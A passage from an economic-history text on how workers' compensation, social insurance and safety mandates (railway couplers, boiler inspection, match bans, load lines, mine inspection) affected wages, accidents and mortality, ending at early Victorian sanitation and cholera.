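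Unions seem to have protected wages in the building trades, where their contracts fixed the wage. But builders also differed from miners in other ways, so Fishback and Kantor compared union and non-union coal districts. In their main estimate, wages fell by 2.68 cents for each cent of benefits in entirely non-union districts, and by 0.44 cents in fully unionised districts, a fall that could be due to chance. For the years up to 1922, the gap disappeared in one of the two versions of the calculation. It held in both versions for the years before 1916, when union membership was a better guide to union strength. Unions probably protected wages, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

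Workers who paid for their own benefits could still be better off, since they had been unable to buy this much insurance before. A government survey of about 7,500 working-class households in 1917–19 supports this, as families saved noticeably less where accident benefits were higher. Fishback and Kantor infer that families had been saving because they could not get enough insurance. A family that moved from Virginia, which still used negligence law, to neighbouring Maryland could have cut its savings by 18 to 25 per cent of the average. The test is indirect, since states with higher benefits may have differed in other ways, but the result held when only states with workers' compensation were compared.

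Employers still had a reason to prevent accidents even when wages were lower. The going wage depended on conditions across the whole labour market, so a firm that prevented an injury would still pay roughly that wage. If its insurance premium was based on its own accident record, it would keep what it saved on premiums.

### Safer factories and deadlier mines

Accident compensation gave employers a reason to prevent accidents, but it also weakened workers' incentive to avoid them, because an injury now cost workers less. Economists call this second effect moral hazard. Which effect is larger depends on who can prevent the accident more cheaply.

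The economist James Chelius studied deaths from machinery in 26 states between 1900 and 1940 and found that the death rate fell where states adopted workers' compensation. David Buffum later reanalysed the same figures with more adjustments. In some versions of his analysis, the fall was smaller and could have been due to chance, so the evidence for manufacturing is suggestive but not strong.

Fishback's study of coal mining in 23 states from 1903 to 1930 found that workers' compensation was associated with a 28 per cent higher death rate, and the earlier laws limiting employers' defences with a 20 per cent higher rate. Buffum, using a slightly different sample, estimated the increase from workers' compensation at 19 per cent. Mining was already so dangerous that a 20 per cent increase meant one extra death a year for every 965 miners.

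Factory owners had cheap ways to prevent accidents. They could fit guards over blades and gears, and a foreman could check on sixty men in about two hours. In a coal mine, the same check took most of a day because the men worked in separate rooms along miles of tunnel. Many of the deaths came from roof falls, which the miner himself was best placed to prevent by stopping to set another prop. But mine owners paid miners by the ton, so miners lost money whenever they stopped to set props. Fishback and Kantor think that once miners knew their families would get compensation, some of them put off setting props to load more coal. Hiring enough supervisors would have cost the owners more than compensating families for the extra deaths, so they paid the compensation.

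Better reporting might explain part of the rise in deaths, but deaths are hard to hide, and two separate samples showed the rise. Nobody observed miners taking more risks, so the claim that they did is inferred from how the work was organised. Fishback and Kantor also say that the rise in deaths did not make miners worse off, because they had chosen higher earnings over safety. This is true only if miners judged the danger correctly. It also leaves out their wives and children, who had no say in the choice.

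Aldrich gives the new laws more credit. Before Congress limited the railways' legal defences in 1908, a worker's death cost a railway perhaps $200. Afterwards it cost about $2,000. In steel, where a few large firms dominated, deaths fell from 0.40 to 0.13 per million hours worked between 1910–13 and 1937–39, and injuries fell from 44.1 to 11.7. Accidents in large firms that had to bear the cost of them fell at about the time one would expect if the laws were responsible. But the steel figures have no comparison group, and new machinery and a more settled workforce would also have made the mills safer.

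### When premiums ignored a firm's record

Aldrich found that small companies did much less to reduce accidents than large ones. Small companies paid about the same insurance premium whatever their accident record, so a safer workshop saved them almost nothing.

Early American insurers mostly set premiums by the industry average, adjusted for the state's benefits and, to a limited extent, for a firm's own inspections and accident record. They gave the record limited weight because small firms had too few accidents to show how safe they were. At the accident rates for manufacturing, a works with 2,000 employees could expect about four deaths and twenty permanent injuries a year, enough to tell a safe works from a dangerous one. A workshop with twenty employees could expect a death about once in 26 years and a permanent injury once in five, so a clean record for three years could be due to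 care or luck. Relying on the record would have meant charging unlucky workshops far too much, which defeats the purpose of insurance. Most states also let large, financially sound firms insure themselves, and those firms bore the whole cost of every accident.

Germany had the same problem with much bigger firms. The law placed employers in mutual associations, one or more for each industry, and each association divided its costs among its members at the end of the year. It grouped plants by type into risk classes and multiplied each plant's wage bill by the risk figure for its class. If a firm had a tenth of the association's total by this measure and the association spent 50,000 marks, the firm would pay 5,000 marks, whoever had caused the accidents. Preventing accidents that would have cost 1,000 marks would save it only 100, and the other members would share the remaining 900.

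Guinnane and Streb put this into a simple model. A firm that pays for all its own accidents will keep buying safety equipment as long as another mark spent prevents at least a mark of accident costs. A firm in a pool of *n* equal firms will stop when another mark no longer prevents *n* marks of costs. With twenty firms in the pool, a guard has to prevent accident costs of more than twenty times its price before a firm gains by fitting it.

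Some of the risk classes were also crude. In 1897 the association for smelting and rolling mills in the Rhineland and Westphalia gave gun-drilling works and non-iron smelters the same risk figure, 35. Its own accident records implied 56 for the gun drillers and 25 for the smelters, so the smelters were paying for the gun drillers' injuries. The government regulator insisted that associations use all their accident records back to 1885, so a mill could pay for years for dangers it had removed. The law allowed discounts for safe firms, but associations rarely gave them. One iron and steel board said in 1914 that granting discounts would only bring a flood of applications and leave members discontented.

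The reported accident rate more than doubled between the 1880s and 1914, to 9.7 per thousand workers. The increase came from minor accidents, which workers had more reason to report once they could claim compensation. Some accidents that would once have been serious may also have become minor. Serious non-fatal injuries fell by about half from the mid-1890s, and deaths fell slowly. Even so, the scheme compensated workers much better than it protected them.

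The regulator pressed associations to create more risk classes, and the Rhineland and Westphalia association went from seven to 33 in 1910. It also encouraged them to write safety rules, such as requiring covers for moving belts and gears, and to send inspectors who could recommend fines. The published version of *Incentives That (Could Have) Saved Lives* (Guinnane and Streb, 2015) concludes that accidents would have fallen earlier and further if the associations had used the rules and the limited financial incentives more consistently. The effect of the rules is hard to measure because associations may have written more of them in response to rising accidents. Whatever the size of that effect, the regulator would have had less need to issue orders if premiums had already given firms a reason to act.

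American workers' compensation now covers about 92 per cent of payroll. Its cost stayed near 1 per cent of covered pay until about 1970 and reached 2.4 per cent in 1990, mainly because of higher benefits and medical bills. Most modern studies find more non-fatal injuries where benefits are higher, though some of the difference is probably due to better reporting. A study by Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi found that the system reduced deaths. Moral hazard should be weakest for deaths, since workers are unlikely to risk death to get their survivors a payment.

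### Poor relief before insurance

Working families lost their income to sickness, old age and unemployment far more often than to accidents. In England the remedy was the Poor Law, which from 1601 made each parish tax its property owners to support its own poor. By the early nineteenth century many southern parishes also supplemented farm labourers' wages, often according to the price of bread and the number of children they had.

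This relief let employers shift part of the cost of supporting their workers onto other ratepayers. A farmer could lay off his men in winter knowing that the whole parish would help to feed them until spring. German taxpayers had a similar complaint about factories before 1871, because injured workers often ended up on local poor relief, to which the factories contributed little.

Poor relief cost about £7 million a year by the early 1830s. After the Captain Swing riots, the government appointed a commission, which reported that relief encouraged idleness and pushed down wages. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 grouped parishes into larger unions under a central authority and aimed to end relief for able-bodied people outside the workhouse. Conditions inside were to be worse than those of the poorest independent labourer, so that only the desperate would apply. Workhouses separated husbands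 from wives and parents from children. Annual spending fell to £4–5 million by the end of the decade.

The lower spending doesn't show that fewer people were in need. The economist Mark Blaug re-examined the commission's evidence in the 1960s and concluded that parishes had mostly been topping up wages where farm work was already seasonal and badly paid. If so, the commission had mistaken a response to low wages for their cause. After the Act, most people on relief still received it at home. Northern factory towns resisted the Act fiercely, and no workhouse could have held all the mill hands unemployed in a trade slump.

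The Poor Law kept many people from starving, but taking relief was humiliating. A man who took it also lost his vote, a rule that Parliament did not fully end until 1918. Under social insurance, by contrast, workers paid contributions and received benefits as a right.

### Bismarck's sickness insurance

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced compulsory sickness insurance under an 1883 law, then accident insurance and, from 1891, pensions. He hoped to win workers away from the socialists, whose meetings he had banned. The Social Democrats voted against the sickness law, saying it would not really improve workers' lives.

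The sickness insurance covered industrial manual workers, who paid two-thirds of the contributions while their employers paid one-third. A sick worker received free treatment and medicine, and at least half the local wage for up to thirteen weeks. The old-age pension was much less generous. It began at 70, an age that few workers reached, and averaged 18 per cent of the wage. By 1900 about twice as many people were claiming disability benefits under the same scheme as were claiming old-age pensions.

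Sick pay also brought moral hazard. Guinnane and Streb's *Moral Hazard in a Mutual Health Insurance System* describes how the miners' funds on which Bismarck built had struggled for decades with miners who pretended to be ill. The new funds sent visitors to workers' homes to check whether they were really ill. These visitors and the funds' doctors also taught families about hygiene.

*Bismarck's Health Insurance and the Mortality Decline* (Bauernschuster, Driva and Hornung, 2019) estimates how many lives the insurance saved in Prussia, the largest German state. It uses difference-in-differences to compare the death rates of manual workers and their families with those of public servants and their families, who mostly lived in the same towns but were not covered. The two rates had moved roughly in parallel from 1877 until the insurance began in 1884. Workers' death rate did not improve for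 the first two years, then began to fall faster than that of public servants.

By the end of the century the insurance had reduced deaths among manual workers and their families by 6.2 to 11.4 per cent. Their death rate fell from 18.8 to 14.0 per thousand over the period, and the insurance accounts for a quarter to nearly half of that fall. The estimates allow for the growth of towns and new waterworks and sewers.

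The comparison could mislead if the makeup of the manual workforce was changing. Young, healthy migrants from the countryside, for example, would have lowered workers' death rate even without insurance. Bauernschuster and colleagues therefore also compared counties by their share of manual workers in 1882, before the insurance began. Deaths fell further where that share had been higher. By this method, the insurance explains about 16.5 per cent of the fall in the death rate of the whole population, including people it did not cover. Miners provide another check because they had had compulsory insurance since 1854, and their death rate did not fall much after 1884.

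Most of the improvement came from fewer deaths from airborne infectious diseases, especially tuberculosis, which doctors could not cure until the 1940s. A visit to a doctor could have cost an uninsured worker more than half a week's wages. Bauernschuster and colleagues think that doctors saved lives mainly by telling families how infection spread, which scientists had only recently discovered. Children's death rates also fell, although children were not usually insured. This fits the finding on women's suffrage and child deaths, where hygiene campaigns also seem to explain much of the decline.

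Deaths fell where funds spent more on doctors, but not where they spent more on sick pay. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because funds in unhealthy places would have paid more sick pay anyway, which could hide its benefit. Sick pay was also meant to keep a family fed and housed while the father was ill, and death rates are a poor measure of whether it did.

The insurance did not reduce deaths from accidents. Bismarck disliked factory regulation, and when an inspector warned him that his own paper mill might explode, he asked, "Where is danger ever completely ruled out?" The historian E. P. Hennock argued that the sickness insurance may even have delayed safety rules. Paying people after they were hurt may have made it easier to put off protecting them, though it is hard to know what Germany would have done without the insurance.

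### Britain in 1911 and the United States in 1935

Britain moved from poor relief to insurance gradually. From 1909 the government paid a pension of up to five shillings a week to people over 70 with low incomes, out of general taxes. David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, had visited Germany to study its system, and the National Insurance Act of 1911 borrowed much from it. For sickness insurance, a male worker paid fourpence a week, his employer threepence and the state about twopence. In return he got a doctor's care and ten shillings a week when ill. The scheme did not cover a doctor for his wife or children, which was a serious weakness, judging by the German results.

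The 1911 Act also created the first compulsory national unemployment insurance. It covered about 2.25 million workers in trades such as building, shipbuilding and engineering, where layoffs were common, and paid seven shillings a week for up to fifteen weeks in a year. The benefit was too small to live on comfortably, but a skilled man who was out of work for a few weeks no longer had to apply for relief under the Poor Law.

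The United States had no national system until the Depression. The Social Security Act of 1935 set up old-age pensions, with workers and employers each paying a tax of 1 per cent of wages from 1937, and pushed the states to create unemployment insurance. It did not include health insurance and, like the Wagner Act, left out farm and domestic workers.

American unemployment insurance adopted experience rating, which let states charge lower taxes to employers who laid off few workers, to encourage firms to keep workers through slow months. However, employers have much less control over a slump than over an unguarded machine, and a tax that rises with layoffs is highest when business is bad. States therefore capped the rates. A firm already paying the maximum could lay off more people without paying more tax, while steadier employers helped pay for the laid-off workers' benefits.

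## Laws that required safer equipment

Accident insurance could give employers a reason to buy safer equipment, but it left the decision to them. Other laws required every firm to install specific equipment, or equipment that did a specific job. These laws worked best where a reliable device already existed and inspectors could easily see whether a firm was using it.

### Couplers and brakes on American railways

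For most of the nineteenth century, American trainmen joined freight cars with a link and pin. A man stepped between two cars as they came together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. *A Dangerous Ride* (Hutchinson, 2012) describes a brakeman named Edward Smith who had already lost all but two of his fingers this way when a coupling crushed his hand in 1877. Most New York railways made their men guide the link with a stick, but someone still had to go between the cars to drop the pin.

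Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873. It works like two half-closed hands that hook together when the cars meet, and a trainman can release it with a lever at the side of the car. In 1889 about 95 per cent of passenger cars had automatic couplers, but only about 6 per cent of freight cars did.

Air brakes had spread just as unevenly. Without them, brakemen walked along the roofs of moving cars and turned a brake wheel on each one. In George Westinghouse's system, a pipe running the length of the train filled a tank on each car with compressed air. When the engineer let air out of the pipe, air from the tanks pushed the brakes on. By 1889 more than 90 per cent of passenger cars had air brakes, but fewer than 8 per cent of freight cars did (Usselman 1984, *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*).

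Usselman attributes the delay largely to the sharing of freight cars. Railways owned more than a million of them by 1889 and constantly passed them from one company's line to another's. If a railway paid for air brakes, its cars would end up scattered across the country, often in trains where the brakes were useless because the cars in front had no air pipe. Some western companies, which had steep mountain lines and fewer partners, adopted air brakes sooner. The Northern Pacific had fitted them to 75 to 80 per cent of its freight cars by 1891, according to notes on railway history from Stanford University.

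The brake also had a fault that showed up only on long trains, where the front cars braked well before the rear ones, which then slammed into them. The Master Car Builders' Association, the railways' technical body, tested brakes on long freight trains in 1886 and 1887, and Westinghouse redesigned the brake in response. The trials also led the association to back Janney's coupler over its many incompatible rivals. A law passed ten years earlier would have forced railways to buy equipment that did not yet work well on freight trains.

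By 1888 the equipment was ready, and campaigners such as Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer, were pressing for a law. According to American Heritage, Coffin had drafted a state law that the railways ignored. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), a new federal agency, then published the first national accident statistics, which showed that about 300 railway workers had died coupling cars in 1889 and about 6,800 had been hurt. The unions strongly supported a federal law. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, writes that the railways generally opposed regulation during the 1880s because of the cost, but that conflicting state laws led some of them to accept it.

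The 1893 statute, *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, required couplers that locked on impact and that men could release without going between the cars, but it did not name Janney's device. It set a penalty of $100, starting in January 1898, for each time a railway hauled an interstate car without such couplers. A railway that had fitted air brakes to enough of its own cars could refuse cars that lacked them, which partly solved the problem of sharing cars. Railways could also no longer argue that a worker hurt by unlawful equipment had assumed the risk. The act let the ICC extend the deadline, and it did so, to August 1900, after many railways pleaded that a depression had left them unable to buy the equipment.

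### What the coupler law added

Hutchinson puts the share of cars with automatic couplers at about 25 per cent when the Act passed, and the share of freight cars with them at about 98 per cent by mid-1901. If the share had kept rising by as many percentage points a year as it had from 1889 until the Act, it would have reached about 63 per cent by 1901. New devices often spread slowly at first and then faster, and an S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches about 90 per cent. These projections are crude, and railways may have bought couplers before 1893 because they expected a law.

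A coupling is safe only if both cars have the new device, so the difference between 63 or 90 per cent and 98 per cent matters more than it seems. If cars meet at random and 63 per cent of them have the device, only about 40 per cent of couplings are safe. At 90 per cent, 81 per cent are safe, and at 98 per cent, 96 per cent are. Even if the railways would have fitted most cars without a law, a law that made them fit the last few could have prevented many accidents.

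McDonald reproduces the federal counts of trainmen and of coupling accidents, from which the rates below follow.

| Year | Coupling deaths per thousand trainmen | Coupling injuries per thousand trainmen |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1897 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1899 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1900 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1901 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1904 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

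Aldrich dates the rate of 1.73 deaths to 1889, but it matches the 1893 count so exactly that it probably belongs to that year. If so, the fall to 0.78 took eight years instead of twelve. Most of the fall came in the first year, before the Act required anything. American Heritage reports that trainmen's casualties fell by 60 per cent in the year after the Act, but coupling casualties fell by 37 per cent. The depression that began in 1893 probably explains much of that drop. Railways moved less freight and employed about 20,000 fewer trainmen, and those they kept were probably more experienced.

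The injury figures are better evidence that the law worked. Injuries were between 28 and 31 per thousand from 1897 to 1899, fell to 11.4 by 1901, when the final deadline passed, and stayed near that level while traffic grew rapidly. The death rate rose again after 1902. Hutchinson links the continuing deaths to bad equipment, since the ICC reported in 1904 that 20 per cent of cars had defective couplers. By 1910 only about 1 per cent did. Congress had meanwhile extended the law to nearly all cars on interstate lines. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could not excuse a defective coupler by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

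The equipment did much less to make the job safe overall. By Aldrich's figures, deaths from all causes fell only from 8.52 to 7.35 per thousand trainmen between 1889 and 1901. Deaths from falling off cars and striking overhead obstructions, the main dangers of braking by hand, dropped from 3.25 to 2.03. Together with coupling deaths, they dropped by 2.17, but the overall rate dropped by only 1.17, so deaths from other causes rose by about one per thousand, probably because trains were heavier and the lines busier.

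British trainmen had neither the law nor automatic couplers, yet their death rate from all causes nearly halved over the same period, from 4.26 to 2.21. British shunters often used a hooked pole to lift the coupling chain from beside the wagons, which may help explain why their coupling deaths started lower. The American equipment removed two dangers, but collisions and derailments depended more on signals, track and how hard the railways worked their men.

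### Steamboat boilers

Congress had first required safer equipment half a century earlier, on steamboats. Their boilers sometimes exploded, most often on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, where builders preferred high-pressure engines. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) combined records of explosions on these rivers with estimates of traffic. Its figures imply four explosions in 1825 and sixteen in 1850. Traffic grew more than thirtyfold between the mid-1820s and about 1850, so explosions per mile travelled fell by almost 90 per cent, even though the public read about more disasters.

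In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce made the usual argument against regulation, that steamboat owners would protect their own property and that captains and engineers would protect their own lives. But many of them did not know how to prevent explosions. Some thought that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Most explosions happened at or near a landing. The pumps that fed the boiler ran off the main shaft, so they stopped when the boat did. The fire kept burning, the water level dropped, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened.

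In 1830 the Treasury paid for boiler experiments by the Franklin Institute, a society of scientists and craftsmen in Philadelphia. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, this was the first federal money for private research. The researchers built one small boiler of glass so that they could watch the water, and they blew up others in a quarry. They found that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler, though engineers had believed that only a sudden rise could. They also tested how heat weakened different metals. Their reports, finished in 1837, recommended inspections and minimum standards for boilers and crews.

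Congress acted only after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing more than 150 people. The resulting *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required a boiler inspection every six months but set no test for the boiler to pass. The owner paid the inspector $5 a visit. Langlois and colleagues write that many inspections were careless or fraudulent, and that even an honest inspector could learn little by looking. The Act also told captains to open the safety valve when they stopped, which kept the pressure down but did not replace the water lost as steam. Courts were to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

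In 1852 Congress replaced the inspection system for passenger boats. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by pumping it full of water to one and a half times its permitted working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or tear instead of exploding. A new boiler of the standard size could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch, so it was tested at 165. Boats also needed a way to feed water to their boilers while stopped, and inspectors could require one safety valve to be out of the crew's reach. Engineers and pilots needed licences. Western boat owners had wanted a new system, partly so that the government would pay for inspections.

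Langlois and colleagues found no effect from the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, explosions per mile were about 65 per cent lower than their main model predicted from the earlier trend and other factors, and deaths were about 83 per cent lower. The estimate for deaths is less reliable because one large explosion could change a year's total. When they projected the pre-1852 pattern forward, explosions were 77 per cent below the projection in 1853 and 42 per cent below it in 1860. This narrowing gap suggests that the law brought forward some improvements that would have come anyway.

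These results have no comparison group, since the law applied to every passenger steamboat. Shortly before 1852, owners had begun fitting better water gauges and separate pumps that kept feeding the boiler at a landing. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have mattered more than the rules, but their model does not measure the effect of research. The effects of the research and the rules are also hard to separate, because river engineers hardly knew of the institute's work until the government summarised it in 1849 and printed 10,000 copies, and Congress required boats to maintain an adequate water supply only three years later. The research also gave inspectors better things to check, whereas the 1838 law had simply asked for their opinion.

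One of the devices required by the 1852 Act failed. Owners had to fit plugs of an alloy that would melt if the boiler got too hot and let the steam escape. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how engineers resisted a patented guard of this type, which had disappeared by the early 1860s. Better boilers also could not prevent other kinds of accident. Scientific American reported 474 steamboat deaths for most of 1860, including 80 from explosions and 308 from collisions. Most of the collision deaths occurred in a single wreck on Lake Michigan.

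### White phosphorus matches

Early friction matches contained white phosphorus, which lights when rubbed on almost anything. Its fumes poisoned match workers. Some developed "phossy jaw", in which the jawbone decayed and often had to be removed, and perhaps one case in five was fatal. Doctors had described the disease by the mid-1840s. In the 1850s, Swedish manufacturers began selling "safety matches", which needed no white phosphorus and lit only when struck on a strip of harmless red phosphorus on the side of the box.

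The new matches cost more, and customers liked matches they could strike on a wall or a boot. A manufacturer that gave up white phosphorus would lose sales to competitors that still used it, so the dangerous matches stayed on sale for another fifty years. Bryant & May, the largest British match company, made both kinds.

In June 1888 the campaigner Annie Besant published an article about low pay and fines at the company's factory in east London. The company tried to make its workers sign a denial, and about 1,400 women and girls went on strike in July. They won within about two weeks. The company ended the fines and agreed to provide a room where workers could eat away from the phosphorus, and the women formed a union. But in 1898 a court fined the company about £25 for failing to report cases of phossy jaw, and the company went on using white phosphorus until 1901.

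The strikers' main grievances were pay and treatment, so the strike did not directly test whether workers could force a change of material. The Salvation Army tried to change what customers bought by opening a factory in 1891 that used only red phosphorus and paid better wages. Its matches cost more, and the factory closed after about ten years. The strike and the appeal to shoppers' consciences were not enough in this case.

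Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872 and Denmark soon followed, but countries with large export trades feared losing business to those without a ban. In 1898 two French chemists found that phosphorus sesquisulphide could be used in matches that lit on any rough surface and did not cause the jaw disease. This removed customers' main objection to giving up white phosphorus. The Berne Convention of 1906 removed the exporters' objection by requiring countries that joined to ban imports and sales of white phosphorus matches as well as their manufacture. Britain at first stayed out but passed its own ban in 1908, effective from 1910.

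The United States did not sign, because Congress doubted that it had the power to ban a manufacturing process. Instead, a 1912 law taxed the matches at two cents per hundred, which was more than they usually cost. The year before, the Diamond Match Company had given up its American patent on the safe compound after President Taft asked it to let competitors use the compound.

Phossy jaw died out among match workers in countries that enforced a ban. The cause of the decline is unusually clear, since workers cannot get the disease without the phosphorus. Nobody has good figures from before the bans, because employers hid cases and the disease could take years to appear. To enforce a ban, an inspector could test a match from any shop, which was much easier than checking the ventilation of every factory.

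### Load lines on ships

An overloaded ship sits low in the water, so waves break over its deck more easily and it has less spare buoyancy in a storm. The remedy was a line painted on the hull that had to stay above the water. The line cost almost nothing, and by the 1830s insurers were already using a rule of thumb for how much of a hull should be above water.

Owners still had reason to overload their ships. Each extra ton of cargo brought in more money, and an owner with full insurance might lose little if the ship sank. Sailors had no such protection, and magistrates could jail those who signed on and then refused to sail. Samuel Plimsoll, a coal merchant and MP, attacked these practices in his 1873 book *Our Seamen* and accused some owners of profiting from shipwrecks. Historians doubt that many did so deliberately, but insurance weakened their reason to be careful.

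When the government dropped a shipping bill in July 1875, Plimsoll lost his temper in the Commons and called the shipowners in Parliament "villains". Public meetings supported him, and ministers quickly passed a temporary law, followed by the Merchant Shipping Act of 1876. The 1876 Act required British ships to carry a load line but let the owner decide where to paint it, and one captain is said to have put it on the funnel. Parliament did not let officials fix the line's position until 1890.

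By the early twentieth century, far fewer British sailors were drowning in wrecks, but the load line was only one of several possible reasons. Steamships, which could keep clear of a dangerous shore in bad weather, were replacing sailing ships, and lighthouses and charts were improving. The 1876 line probably did little, since an owner who wanted to overload could paint it higher. The 1890 rules gave inspectors something they could check from the quayside, though owners complained that foreign ships could still load more deeply. Parliament extended the rules to foreign ships at British ports in 1906, and most shipping nations agreed on a common standard in 1930.

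### The miners' safety lamp

Coal seams give off methane, which miners' candles could ignite. An explosion at Felling colliery in north-east England killed 92 men and boys in 1812, and local campaigners asked the chemist Humphry Davy for help. His lamp of 1815 surrounded the flame with fine wire gauze, which let air in but carried heat away so quickly that the flame could not pass through and light the gas outside. Davy did not patent the lamp, so any mine could use it, and many soon did without being legally required to.

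A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that mining accidents in Northumberland and Durham had killed 447 people in the eighteen years before the safety lamp was introduced and 538 in the eighteen years after. The lamp worked in still air, but a strong draught could push the flame through the gauze, and a tear or dent could let it through. It also gave so little light that miners sometimes opened it. More importantly, owners used it to work seams that had been too gassy for candles, and some relied on it instead of paying for ventilation.

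Those totals do not prove that the lamp failed. Mines in the two counties produced considerably more coal in the later period, so deaths per ton may have barely changed or even fallen. Earlier accidents were also more likely to go unrecorded. Without the lamp, owners might have left the gassy seams alone or sent men into them with candles. The figures do suggest that owners took much of the benefit as extra coal instead of extra safety. Parliament could have prevented some of this by also requiring good ventilation, but it did not do so until the 1850s.

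### Weak inspectors and strong employers

In the United States, Pennsylvania set up the first state mining commission in 1869, and other coal states followed. Most of these commissions had little power, and mining became more dangerous. According to Aldrich, deaths in American soft-coal mines rose from 2.52 to 3.53 per thousand workers between 1890–94 and 1900–04, while the British rate fell from 1.61 to 1.28. He attributes much of the gap to American mining methods, which made supervision difficult and used much more explosives.

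Fishback (2005), in *The Irony of Reform*, examined whether large employers had weakened the safety laws. He counted how many of thirteen common mine-safety rules each of 23 coal states had in 1902, 1910, 1920 and 1930, and how much each spent on inspection. He compared both with the average size of the state's mines, allowing for union membership, the number of miners and lasting differences between states. States whose mines averaged about 36 more workers had about half a rule fewer and spent 64 cents less per miner on inspection, a large difference given that most states spent less than $2 per miner in 1902 (all in 1967 prices).

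The result for the number of rules could fairly easily be due to chance. The spending result is stronger statistically, but a state with a few big mines may need fewer inspectors per miner than one with many small mines. Fishback's argument therefore depends partly on how the laws worked in practice. In West Virginia, mine owners helped write the 1907 law, and the owner of several mining properties became chief inspector the next year. Inspectors earned so little that many resigned, and a governor complained in 1919 that mule drivers earned more.

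When inspectors did prosecute, they mostly prosecuted miners. Of 163 prosecutions in West Virginia in 1910, 159 were against miners, and in Pennsylvania between 1908 and 1911, 392 of 489 were against mine workers. Some of these cases may have been justified, since a miner who broke a rule about explosives could kill everyone nearby. In earlier work, Fishback had found that only three kinds of rule clearly reduced deaths. These required foremen to visit workplaces more often, and miners to use safer explosives and not ride on coal cars. All three at least partly controlled what miners did. Owners could use such laws to impose rules they had struggled to enforce themselves, and they had less reason to support rules that cost them money.

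Fishback and Aldrich both found that more spending on inspection reduced accidents, so the small budgets probably led to more deaths. Technical research helped even without strong enforcement. The federal Bureau of Mines, founded in 1910 with no power to regulate, developed methods that reduced explosions. But six explosions killed 276 miners in 1940, and Congress introduced federal mine inspection the following year.

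In manufacturing, by contrast, states with larger factories tended to introduce factory inspectors earlier, and each additional worker in the average factory raised a state's chance of adopting them in a given year by about 5 per cent. Reformers may have worked harder where factories were large. Large firms may also have welcomed rules that would cost their smaller competitors more, as Britain's large steam mills may have done in 1833. Fishback cannot tell these explanations apart. He also suggests that owners found it harder to organise against laws covering many industries and to oppose laws that protected women and children.

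Employers still influenced the details. Washington State's 1903 law required "proper" guards on machines, and two years later manufacturers persuaded the legislature to change the word to "reasonable". The change helped them little, because the state's supreme court eventually ruled that a machine that had caused an accident must have lacked the necessary guard.

In March 1911 a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist Factory in New York killed 146 garment workers. Many survivors reported that a door to a stairway had been locked, which was illegal. When the city let the architects leave out a staircase, they had promised to extend the fire escape to the ground, but it reached only to the second floor. A state inspector had reported the fire escape as inadequate shortly before the fire, but the city's building department was responsible for fire escapes, and it had 47 inspectors for 50,000 buildings.

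New York then passed stricter fire laws and quadrupled its spending on labour matters in four years. The new total was still only about 69 cents per factory worker, and probably no more than half of it paid for inspections. In February 1916 the *New York Times* reported that inspectors had found 3,711 violations of the new stairway rules. The owners had corrected 246 of them, and the state had begun two prosecutions.

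## Clean water, sewers and public spending

Safer machines did not clean the water that mill workers drank at home. Between 1838 and 1844, about 30 of every 100 Liverpool children who reached their first birthday died before their fifth. Around Morchard Bishop, a farming parish in Devon, about 9 in 100 did. *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020) puts life expectancy at birth in those years at 27 in Liverpool and 28 in Manchester.

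Towns were dangerous long before they had factories. Crowding helped infections spread, trade and migration kept bringing in new ones, and most human and horse waste went uncollected. In London in the mid-eighteenth century, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies died in their first year, compared with 236 in Liverpool in 1838–44. Industrialisation did harm partly by moving many people into places like these. By 1851 more than half the population of England and Wales lived in settlements of 2,500 or more.

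Historians disagree about whether the fast-growing towns became deadlier. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argued that life expectancy in them fell in the 1830s and 1840s, and Szreter blamed councils that cared mainly about keeping local taxes low. Davenport found that deaths among children aged one to four also rose in country parishes, and in Stockholm, which was hardly growing. She thinks a more dangerous form of scarlet fever was an important cause of the rise. The disease accounted for 13 to 15 per cent of deaths at those ages in England and Wales between 1851 and 1880, but 3.6 per cent in the 1880s. Some of the later fall in child deaths was therefore probably not due to clean water, sewers or better food.

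### A purchase no household could make alone

A family with higher wages could eat better, but it could not easily buy clean water if the neighbours' cesspits leaked into the well. Suppose a town of 5,000 houses needs sewers costing £50,000. Repaid over 30 years at 4 per cent interest, that comes to about £2,890 a year, or 11s 7d a house, less than a week's pay for a town labourer. The town could afford this, but no owner could solve the problem alone, because a landlord who drained only his own cottages would leave his tenants exposed to everybody else's waste.

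If the council built the sewers for everyone, the same landlord would pay nearly £12 a year in rates, the local tax on property, while his tenants got most of the benefit. Unless he could raise their rents, he had good reason to vote against the scheme. The owner of an uphill villa with a private well had even less to gain.

Private companies could sell water because they could cut off customers who did not pay, and they laid most of the new pipes in the first half of the nineteenth century. Sewers were harder to sell because a household that refused to pay still gained when its neighbours connected. Early attempts to run sewerage as a private business failed, according to *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline* (Aidt, Davenport and Gray, 2022).

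### The dispute over cholera

England and Wales began registering deaths nationally in 1837, and William Farr, who compiled the figures, could show which districts had the highest mortality. Edwin Chadwick, secretary of the commission that ran the new Poor Law, used similar figures to report in 1842 that the average age at death in labourers' families was 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. This comparison overstates the difference in mortality, because the average age at death is lower where there are more young children, even if each child is no more likely to die.

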